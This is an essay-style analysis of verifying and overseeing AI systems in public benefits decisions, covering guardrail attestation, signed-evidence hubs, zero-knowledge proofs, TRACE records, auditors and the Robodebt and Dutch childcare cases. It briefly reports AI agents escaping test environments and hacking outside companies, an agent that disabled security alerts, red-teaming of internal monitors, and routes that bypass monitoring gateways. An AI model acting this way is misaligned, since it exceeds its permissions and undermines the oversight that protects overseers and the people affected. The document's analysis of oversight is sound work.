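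A student could compare a rent figure with an income figure in much less than 40 minutes. A benefits model could count a foreign bank account against the claimant without the account appearing in its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

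Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity rather than the text it writes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first hoped to find single neurons that stood for single concepts, then turned to combinations of neurons, and in 2023 had early success on small models. On real language models, however, different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Lie detectors built from these maps generally did no better than simpler methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains why his team gave up on complete reverse-engineering and now judges its methods by whether they help with practical tasks.

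The company Goodfire has since revived some of the optimism. Its researcher Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in large models can be understood after all. He estimates from preliminary audits of a model with 32 billion weights that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but thinks that some reactions went too far and that interpretability is still not close to solved.

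Anthropic has full access to its own models, yet it still combines interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, according to Help Net Security.

Interpretability tools could still help a claimant. If they showed that the model's representation of "foreigner" was active just before it wrote "refuse", a court would have good reason to order an investigation. Failing to find that signal would be much weaker evidence, because the tool might have missed it or the model might have used the bank account as a stand-in for being foreign. A certificate would require the signal to be absent for all claims, including those on which nobody has run the tool.

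### The same weights in another setting

Even if we knew how a model's weights respond to every possible text, we would also need to know the setting in which they are used to predict its replies. Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, which its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation describes as two configurations with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity. The 5.2 generation has the same arrangement. Suppose two people ask for help with breaking into a computer network as part of an authorised security check. A Mythos user may get an answer from the model. According to Help Net Security, a filter blocks the request for a Fable user, and an older model responds instead. A hash of the shared weights would be the same for both users, and nobody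 could predict either reply from it.

Tools and permissions have a similar effect. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent had taken the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. If it had had the same weights and instruction but no permission to switch off the alerts, its misreading would not have affected security.

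Suppose the agency is short of staff and adds a similar instruction to the benefits model's system prompt, telling it to avoid unnecessary letters to claimants. The model used to request missing documents, but now it refuses the claim instead. This hurts foreign claimants most, because their documents more often take weeks to arrive. The instruction doesn't mention nationality and the weights are unchanged, but the agency's earlier tests didn't cover the system with this instruction in place.

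The agency can control part of the setting by committing to the prompt, the filters and the list of tools, and by testing again whenever one of them changes. It cannot commit to what the residence register will return next year, or to how claimants will write once advice websites list the phrases that succeed. It also cannot prevent the law from changing. Suppose the model has always counted a foreign bank account as a sign of undeclared income, and a court then rules that this amounts to using nationality. The model's files and their hashes would be unchanged, and it would give the same answers as the day before, but some of its refusals would now be unlawful.

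## Certifying that a limit was enforced on each decision

Nobody can certify what a model will do with every possible claim, but an agency may not need to. It can let the model propose any decision and run each proposal through a fixed check before it affects a claimant. If the check is a short program, people can read all of it, and attestation can prove that it checked a particular decision.

This approach depends on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the check ran on a given decision, which hardware or a cryptographic proof can establish. The second is that the check blocks everything it should. This is a claim about behaviour, and it is easier to support than the same claim about a language model only if the check is much simpler than the model.

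### Proving that a filter ran

Many AI services pass their answers through a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe ones, but users have only the operator's word that it is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets an operator prove it. The operator puts the filter inside an open-source program that handles everything going into and out of its AI agent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) measures this program when it starts, and the operator then loads its own agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement together with

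*d* = *H*(*x*, *r*)

where *H* is a hash function, *x* is the user's request and *r* is the answer. The user then checks the measurement and the hash in the usual way.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on messaging platforms. They altered a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed report, or the answer itself, and each change made verification fail. Generating and filtering answers took 25 to 38 percent longer in a TEE than outside one. Signing added a tenth of a second, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

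Proving that a filter ran therefore adds fairly little overhead, but the filters made many mistakes. One filter, Llama Guard 3, is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe texts in the test, and 41 percent of the texts it flagged were harmless. It also ran on another company's servers, so the attestation covered the program that called the model but not the model itself. The other filter, which looked up an answer's claims on the web, caught 81 percent of the false answers, but 29 percent of the answers it flagged were true.

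A dishonest operator can also study the published filter and find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and attaches a valid proof to every answer. They warn operators not to advertise the system as proof of safety, and advise restricting the operator's secret part to text instructions, because an agent that could run commands inside the TEE might get round the filter.

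The benefits agency could attest that a filter blocks any refusal letter mentioning nationality. The refused claimant's letter would pass because it cites only a mismatch between income and rent. Checking whether the mismatch is real requires facts from somebody who knows the claimant's income.

### Signed evidence before an action

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), the model for controlling AI agents comes from the way institutions control doctors and judges. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. An AI agent could likewise plan however it wanted, but would have no power to carry out certain actions itself. To get one carried out, it would go through these steps:

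1. The agent declares the action it wants. A control program, the hub, issues a random identifier for this one request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each source. The signature covers the facts, the identifier, the name of the source and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, every identifier matches, and no statement is missing or out of date.
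4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the signed facts. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or issues a permit for that action only. Otherwise it refuses.
5. The hub records the decision and its evidence in a log that exposes any later change.

The agent can carry the evidence but cannot forge it, because it does not hold the sources' keys. The identifier prevents the agent from using one patient's clearance for another.

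In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent may release new software only if the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, at least two people approved it, no review comments remain open, and a scan found no serious flaws. The rule consists of six comparisons that anyone can read, and anyone with the log can repeat the decision and get the same result.

### Stopping a benefit

Suppose the agency lets its model look for people who no longer qualify for a benefit they receive. Parliament allows this provided the agency does not stop a benefit without a signed income record, a named official's approval and a notice to the claimant. The tax office signs the income record, the official signs the approval with a personal key, and the postal service signs a receipt for the notice. The payment system accepts orders to stop a benefit only from the hub.

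| Error | Why the hub refuses |
|---|---|
| The model relies on a rumour of undeclared work in a caseworker's note | No signed income record |
| The model attaches an approval that an official gave for somebody else | The identifier belongs to another request |
| The model reuses last year's income record | The record has expired |
| After a faulty update, the model tries to stop 5,000 payments overnight | No official has approved them |
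| The model proposes to stop a payment without telling the claimant | No receipt for a notice |

The hub catches these errors whatever caused them, so nobody has to understand the model. Other errors get through because the condition does not say quite what parliament meant:

- It requires an income record but does not require the income to be too high. If the record shows that the claimant still qualifies and the official doesn't notice, the hub allows the stop.
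- It covers only stopping a benefit. The agency could cut a payment to one euro a month or suspend it "pending review". The claimant with the foreign passport gets no protection at all, because the agency refused a new claim and there was no payment to stop.
- It requires a notice but does not say when or where. A letter that goes to an old address, or arrives on the day the money stops, is enough.
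- It requires approval but not thought. If the model proposes 300 stops a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the agency needs about seven officials doing nothing else. An official who approves each one in ten seconds produces the same signature.

Parliament could fix the first three by rewording the condition. Requiring thought is harder, because a signature carries no trace of it.

Even a well-worded condition would depend on the facts being true. If the tax office confuses two people with the same name, it will sign the wrong income figure and the hub will accept it. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the honesty and security of the sources a foundational assumption. The sources also have to be independent. If the agency ran its own income register and its own mailroom, all three signatures would come from the organisation that wants to stop the payment.

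A check on single actions also cannot detect bias in whom the model chooses to investigate. Suppose 10,000 foreigners and 90,000 citizens receive the benefit, and 5 percent of each group earn too much to qualify. If the model examines every foreigner's file but only one in ten citizens' files, it will stop 500 payments to foreigners and 450 to citizens. Every stop is correct and has all its signatures, yet foreigners lose their benefits at ten times the rate of citizens. The model has used nationality, which parliament forbade, at a stage the hub doesn't control. Anyone who could match the hub's log with claimants' nationalities would see the difference in rates but not its cause.

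Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can break a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and compares this to a doctor who writes a proper prescription for an improper purpose. The paper concludes that the main open problem is deciding which actions need evidence and what evidence to require, which is more a matter of judgement than of technology.

### Proving that an action satisfies a formal rule

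Salfeld-Nebgen's hub needs access to the evidence, including the claimant's income. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to each action a proof that it satisfies a formal rule. The system that receives the action can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work. With a zero-knowledge proof, the system doesn't need access to the private facts either.

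The method translates the rule into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false:

| Rule | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| *a* equals *b* | (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup> |
| *P* and *Q* | *P* + *Q* |
| *P* or *Q* | *P* × *Q* |
| *P* holds for every item in a list | The sum of *P* over the items |

A sum of nonnegative numbers is 0 only if every number is 0, and a product is 0 if any factor is 0. Squaring each difference prevents an error of +3 in one place from cancelling an error of −3 in another.

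Suppose the agency may stop a payment if an official approved it or the claimant asked for it, and if the notice went to the address on file. The formula is

(*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*c* − 1)<sup>2</sup> + (*n* − *m*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *a* is 1 if an official approved and 0 if not, *c* is 1 if the claimant asked and 0 if not, and *n* and *m* are code numbers for the address on the notice and the address on file. If the official approved and both addresses have the code 7, the result is 0 and the payment system accepts the stop. If the official did not approve and the claimant did not ask, the result is 1. If the official approved but the notice went to the address with code 4, the result is 9. In the last two cases, the agency cannot produce a valid proof.

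The certificate contains an identifier for the rule, the proposed action, the public data, the approved settings of the proof system, and the proof. The proof shows only that some private values make the formula 0. The formula must therefore tie each value to a signed or committed record, or the agency could simply choose *m* to equal *n*.

Gabbay uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between the formal rule and the legal or ethical requirement behind it, and argues that mathematics alone cannot close this gap. If the claimant has moved and the agency never updated the file, *n* still equals *m*. The proof is valid, but the claimant never learns about the decision and cannot object. Requiring the claimant to confirm receipt would fix this, but then people could keep a benefit indefinitely by not opening their mail. Somebody has to choose between these failures, and the proof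 will enforce that choice.

The proposal is still mostly theory. Gabbay proves that the arithmetic matches the logic, but describes the conversion into efficient proof systems as ongoing work and reports no proving times. A working version would also need a program to translate rules into formulas, and an error in that program could make valid proofs meaningless.

### TRACE, a common record of what agents did

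An auditor inspecting many agencies needs their evidence in a common format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for signed records of what AI agents do. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and launched it in June 2026. On August 25, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would govern the specification independently of any vendor.

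TRACE ties its records to hardware because a signed log written by an agent's own software is weak evidence. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to one kept by an aircraft's crew, and a hardware report to a sealed flight recorder. The log can record that somebody authorised an action, and the hardware report can reveal that the machine was running a different model from the one the operator named. Sokolov tested a way of binding the log to the hardware report on a simulated security chip. The check flagged a swapped model and rejected an old report and a forged outcome. The simulation shows that the procedure works but not how secure real chips would be.

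The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* contains:

- the agent's identity
- the model's name and version, and a hash of its weights
- the type of processor and the measurement of the software
- a hash of the rules in force, and whether the system enforced them
- how confidential the data was
- the number of tool calls and a hash of the list
- where the software was built
- a verifier's assessment and a link to a public log

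The model in the sample is one of Anthropic's closed models, so the hash of its weights would have to come from Anthropic.

The project's main working example is cMCP, a gateway between an agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against written rules inside a TEE, then allows it, blocks it, or removes part of the data. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the operator can choose among three modes. In enforcing mode, the default, the gateway blocks forbidden calls. In advisory mode it logs them but lets them proceed, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks them. A record from advisory mode can have a valid signature even if every forbidden call went through, so an auditor has to check the mode as well as the signature. The gateway can also run on an ordinary computer, but the record then isn't backed by a hardware report.

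TRACE is still at an early stage. Infosecurity Magazine reported nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks, but automated systems also download such libraries, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations rely on TRACE for real decisions. The magazine also reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had withdrawn an earlier statement that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work. AgenTrust describes cMCP as a developer preview that may change before version 1.0. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique reported in July that the project had successfully checked genuine hardware reports from Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

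*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) states that a record does not prove "that the policy is the right policy" and that it covers only the gateway. The record shows which tools the agent called and what the gateway decided, but not what a tool then did. If the agent told the payment system to stop one claimant's benefit and the system stopped another's, the record would still look correct.

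### Routes around the check

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, has said that TRACE lets companies prove what their AI agents "actually did". This is true only of actions that pass through the gateway. To show why such records matter, OPAQUE (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models found an unexpected way out of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But an agent that escapes by an unmonitored route makes no calls to the gateway, so the record would omit those actions.

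Agents can also gain new ways to act while they run. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code that adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under existing systems, its certificate remains valid. Zhou proposes including a hash of the agent's complete list of tools in the certificate and refusing access whenever the current list doesn't match. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only its public description, so the check would miss a change inside the tool.

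At the benefits agency, the rule about signed evidence protects claimants only if the payment system accepts stop orders only from the hub. Agencies usually keep another way into the system for repairs and emergencies. An administrator who can edit the payments database directly can still stop a benefit without an income record, approval or notice, and the hub's log will not record it.

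## Whether verified evidence makes an agency answerable to citizens

Suppose the benefits agency closes every back door into its payment system and attaches valid evidence to each decision. Its minister could then argue that the agency answers to citizens. The argument has six premises:

1. Citizens, through their representatives, set the rule that the agency must follow.
2. Somebody can write the rule as a condition that a program or an auditor can check.
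3. The evidence covers everything that affects the decision.
4. Someone independent of the agency and its supplier checks the evidence.
5. A failed check has consequences.
6. Citizens can contest the rule and change it.

If all six premises are true, the agency meets Bovens's definition of accountability, and citizens also control the standard by which the forum judges it. Cryptographic evidence can support much of the premise about coverage, and it makes independent checking easier. The other premises depend on parliaments, courts, regulators and voters, any of which can fail.

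### An unlawful rule, applied to everyone

In 2015 Australia's government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare it believed it had overpaid. According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure.

The department relied on income averaging. It took a person's yearly income from tax office data and spread it evenly across the year, although the law based the benefit on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job and claims $600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, and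 at that income the benefit would be only $100. The software therefore calculates a debt of

13 × ($600 − $100) = $6,500

although the person owes nothing.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Schneider recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that, according to the royal commission, people knew from the beginning that the scheme conflicted with social security law.

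If the department had committed to its averaging formula in advance and attached a zero-knowledge proof to every debt notice, every proof would have been valid, because the department applied the same formula to everyone. Ministers could have cited the proofs in the scheme's defence.

A supporter of attestation can reply that the department would have proved the wrong statement. A checking program based on the statute would require the person's income for each fortnight, which a yearly total doesn't contain, so the department would have had to collect payslips to complete the proof. This reply is sound, but it depends on who writes the program. The New Daily reported that the royal commission heard evidence of officials ignoring questions and advice about the scheme's legality. If those officials had also commissioned the checking program, it would probably have tested only whether the software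 averaged correctly.

The case also shows that "set democratically" can mean two things. An elected minister proposed Robodebt, but it broke a statute that an elected parliament had passed. A proof of compliance can refer to only the scheme or the statute, and somebody has to choose the right one.

Pamuk borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between forensic accountability, which assesses conduct against existing norms, and agent-centred accountability, in which officials owe an account to the people they act for, who choose the criteria. A compliance proof can help only with the forensic kind. Pamuk considers this appropriate for systems that simply apply existing law to individual cases, but argues that machine learning systems also create rules, because they attach advantages and disadvantages to patterns that nobody legislated. If the benefits model has learned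 that a mismatch between income and rent predicts fraud, the agency has in effect adopted a policy. Pamuk would expect officials to defend it in public, as they would a change to benefit rates.

### Laws that leave the details open

Parliament banned the "use" of nationality without defining the word. Kroll and colleagues explain that legislators often do this because a majority may agree on vague wording when no precise version has majority support. Legislators may also worry about situations they have not foreseen, or want to see which solutions work before choosing one. A US law, for example, requires phone companies to get the "approval of the customer" before sharing certain data, but does not define approval. Courts settle such questions case by case.

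Precise laws can become outdated. US rules on police access to electronic records date from when people kept their files on their own computers, and they fit poorly now that service providers hold most of those files.

Kroll and colleagues advise programmers to build systems that a court can review, such as a visa lottery that anyone with the random seed can rerun. But software cannot leave a question open as a statute can. If parliament does not decide whether counting a foreign bank account amounts to using nationality, the company's engineers will decide it, or the model will pick up an answer from its training data without anyone noticing.

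Writing the rule as a checkable condition would force the choice into the open. Members of parliament would have to vote on bank accounts, and voters could see how they voted. This is a real democratic gain, but it has costs:

- **The law might not pass.** A majority for banning the use of nationality may fall apart over a list of forbidden proxies.
- **Officials lose discretion.** In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a machine learning tool gives each child referred to the authorities a risk score, which staff consider when deciding whether to investigate. Pamuk cites research that found racial disparities in the scores, which staff reduced because they distrusted the tool. A rule that bound them to the score would have removed this correction.
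- **The authors gain a lasting advantage.** Whoever holds power when the agency adopts the condition decides what counts as compliance, and every valid proof afterwards makes their choice look like a neutral fact.

US discrimination law can make a bad rule particularly hard to correct once people have its results. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test because minority candidates had passed at about half the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination before it discards results for such a reason. Kroll and colleagues conclude that the safest course is to design a system to avoid discrimination before using it.

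Some of these problems are avoidable. Parliament could give each approved condition an expiry date, so that renewing it would require a new vote. The agency could let caseworkers overrule the model and record each override as an input. This would preserve discretion and let auditors count how often caseworkers use it, and for whom. Parliament could also limit formal conditions to narrow questions, such as whether the model read the nationality entry, and leave disputes about bank accounts to the courts. The certificate would then cover less, but Parliament would avoid settling a political question by accident.

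### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that a system for selecting risky applications had used Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as an indicator. The administration had also kept records of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities after it no longer needed them.

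If the administration had committed to its selection rule, an oversight body could have required proof that the risk score itself passed the passport test. The rule used nationality directly, so some applicants' scores would have differed under the test, and the administration could not have produced a valid proof. A parent who asked for one would have had grounds for a complaint long before any inquiry.

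Verified evidence can make an agency answerable only if it covers the selection stage. Parents saw the demand for repayment, but not the score that had led officials to check their file. If the administration had attested only its final decisions, each demand might have passed verification. The authority also found that officials had used nationality when investigating suspected organised fraud, and a proof about the scoring software would not have covered searches by staff.

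The injustice also went beyond nationality. Parents who could not account for a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The parliamentary committee's report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax administration. As with Robodebt, evidence that officials had applied the repayment rule consistently would have supported the government against the people it had wronged.

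The gap between the final decision and the selection stage would be easier to notice if every certificate listed what it left out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a finding state its "evaluation boundary", which includes the system version, the permitted uses, the data and tools that influence the outcome, who can decide, and the parts that nobody reviewed. The finding should not carry over to another workflow, group of users or jurisdiction. Under this rule, a certificate for the Dutch repayment decisions would have had to state that it excluded the choice of whom to investigate.

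A well-drawn boundary doesn't help if the evidence inside it is missing. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside contractor for data from its algorithmic system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not provide credible, complete data on time, which hampered later audits. If the contract had required the contractor to commit to each record as it was created, the auditor could have detected gaps and later changes, but would still have needed the power to obtain the records.

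### Who does the checking

Anyone with a laptop can check that a zero-knowledge proof is valid, but a refused claimant would still need an expert to explain which statement it proves, where the commitment came from and what the statement leaves out.

Pamuk argues that transparency can increase dependence on experts. Technical disclosures need interpreters, who often come from the company that built the system. The interpreters choose what to simplify and leave out, which gives them power over officials and the public, and few existing institutions can hold them to account.

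The Allegheny tool is Pamuk's main example. The county was unusually open about the tool, publishing much of its data and its methods, commissioning two outside evaluations and an ethics study, and letting a researcher watch staff at work. Researchers still disagreed about whether the tool treated families fairly. The designers reported that it reduced racial bias, one commissioned evaluation found no significant bias, and other researchers found racial disparities or discrimination against poor families. County officials never justified the choices behind the tool in a forum the affected families could easily reach, so the dispute stayed among academics.

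A defender of attestation can answer that people also depend on experts to judge bridges and medicines. This is tolerable when they can consult rival experts, which cryptographic evidence makes easier. A claimants' association could hire its own cryptographer to examine a published proof without the company's permission, while an ordinary audit needs its cooperation. But a rival expert can only challenge what the proof covers. In Allegheny County, people disagreed about what fairness required, and a proof could not have settled that disagreement.

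Independent watchdogs can also fail. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the royal commission's report contained damning comments on Australia's ombudsman and information commissioner, two offices responsible for overseeing the government.

Several US states now want a new kind of watchdog, the independent verification organisation. In the usual proposal, this is a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and bills as of October 2026. The main ones would do little for the refused claimant:

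| Measure | What it does | What it would mean for a benefits decision |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed in May 2026 | Lets up to five approved organisations check AI systems against state standards in a pilot | Could cover the system if the supplier volunteered |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026 | Requires large AI developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028 | Covers only catastrophic risks |
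| California SB 813, passed in September 2026 | Lets the state approve verifiers that show expertise and independence | Nobody has to hire them |
| California AB 1405, passed in September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | Identifies auditors but orders no audits |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months | Covers only catastrophic risks |

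Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus on the largest developers and on catastrophes. Under a draft bill that Anthropic floated, the government would act only when an evaluation found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model would kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Robodebt would not have qualified, however much it cost, because it involved none of these threats.

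They also doubt that enough independent evaluators exist. Few people are qualified, and many of them share professional circles and views about risk with the companies' staff. Companies also usually decide who may evaluate them and on what terms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within a company, with access to its staff, documents and internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, a March 2026 pilot. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question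 the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without approval, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

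A separate METR study, which appeared on November 5, showed how redactions can limit outside scrutiny. After analysing Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

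METR could make such redactions less of a problem by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full text alongside the redacted version. A court or regulator that later obtained the original could then check that it matched the commitment.

Embedded evaluators can discover things that a proof of inference can't show, such as whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alarms. METR can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, but it isn't a full accountability forum because it can't impose consequences. The public also did not choose it. METR accepts donations, and the companies don't pay it, although they let it use their models for free. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns first to the company's board or another oversight body, and then to the government if that fails.

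### Roots of trust in another country

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. If a European benefits agency uses their chips to attest which model decided a claim, its evidence ultimately depends on keys controlled by a company that has no duty to explain itself to the claimant's parliament. The model and the laboratory that tested it may also be American. To show that it is accountable, the agency would be relying on organisations that its citizens cannot hold to account.

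Mathematical proofs remove the chip maker from this chain but not the model's developer, who holds the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that groups of countries could help with the hardware by setting up shared certification authorities, which no single country could build alone. However, governments would need years to agree on who runs such an authority, and a small country might have little more influence over it than over Intel.

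A foreign root of trust also has an advantage, because the claimant's own government has a motive to hide a violation and an American chip maker has little reason to help it. If the government's interior ministry controlled the key, parliament could supervise it more easily, but the government could also misuse it more easily. The best arrangement would probably combine roots whose owners have no common interest in lying, such as a foreign chip maker and a domestic court that keeps the list of approved software.

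None of this would stop a determined state. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, including ways of verifying which model is running. Fifteen have a technical basis already in commercial use, but Ansari judges none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the system itself. Most benefits agencies lack such capabilities, although their governments may have them. Citizens therefore need other protections, such as journalists, courts and elections, against a state willing to forge evidence.

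### What happens after a failed check

The strongest new legal powers belong to the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says companies must also notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

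These powers would apply to the company that built the benefits model. The duties for the agency's own system come from a different part of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems, which cover systems that judge eligibility for public benefits. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that an amendment postponed these rules until December 2, 2027. Until then, the refused claimant would have to rely mainly on older laws about discrimination, data protection and administrative decisions.

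The Commission has not yet fully tested its new powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. The Act exempts some research activities, so the companies may argue it does not cover internal tests. The Commission may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

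None of the laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues list requires cryptographic attestation. The EU, US and UK regimes that Ansari compares do not require it either. They base their thresholds on the computing power used to train a model and impose no duty at the stage when it answers requests. The two surveys do not cover every country or sector. The nearest requirement in the AI Act is probably Article 50, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The mark shows that a machine produced a text, but not which model produced it or under which rule. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored has voluntarily given outsiders a way to confirm that an answer came from the tested version.

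Parliament could require attestation and provide that an order to stop a benefit has no legal effect without a valid proof. The payment would then continue until the agency supplied one, so the claimant would not need to sue and the agency would have a strong reason to keep its evidence in order. For a new claim without a valid proof, the law could grant the benefit by default or send the file to a caseworker. A caseworker is the better choice because default grants would be expensive if a software fault broke the proofs for a week.

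Such a law would have changed little in Australia, where the proofs would have been valid. Consequences there came from courts and politics. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the new government had promised the inquiry during the election. The commission heard 115 witnesses, and its report included a sealed chapter that referred individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). In the Netherlands, the cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits affair. Voters and their representatives could impose these consequences because they could judge the rule as well as how it was applied, but they acted years after the harm began.

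### Contesting and changing the rule

A claimant with a valid proof that a different bank account would have changed the result knows how to get a grant next time. Pamuk warns that such explanations can increase the state's power over the people who receive them. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to review foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. In its first month and a half, 1,400 visa revocations were reported. If the government told a student which phrases had led to the revocation, other students would delete similar phrases, and the policy would restrict speech more effectively. The student would still not know how officials had defined support for terrorism, or whether the definition was fair.

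Pamuk would instead require officials to justify the system as a whole. After Britain's exam algorithm lowered students' grades in 2020, such explanations let the public connect the harm to particular choices. The head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Cryptography could supply some of the evidence, such as verified refusal rates by nationality, but officials would still have to defend those rates.

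Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that holding individuals and organisations accountable is necessary but not enough, because citizens should collectively control whether and how the state uses AI. Most decisions about AI standards happen in what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called subpolitics, politics within a circle of experts or interest groups. Cryptographers who decide what a proof should cover are such a circle, and most citizens will never hear of their choices, though the choices may be good.

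Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a weak form of democratic control that covers only the government's own use of AI. A public register would help, and Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam have required one. The strong form covers AI throughout society, including whether to use it at all in some areas. That question should come early because the effects of automation can outlast the system. After Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, social workers did not recover the skills and responsibilities they had lost to automation.

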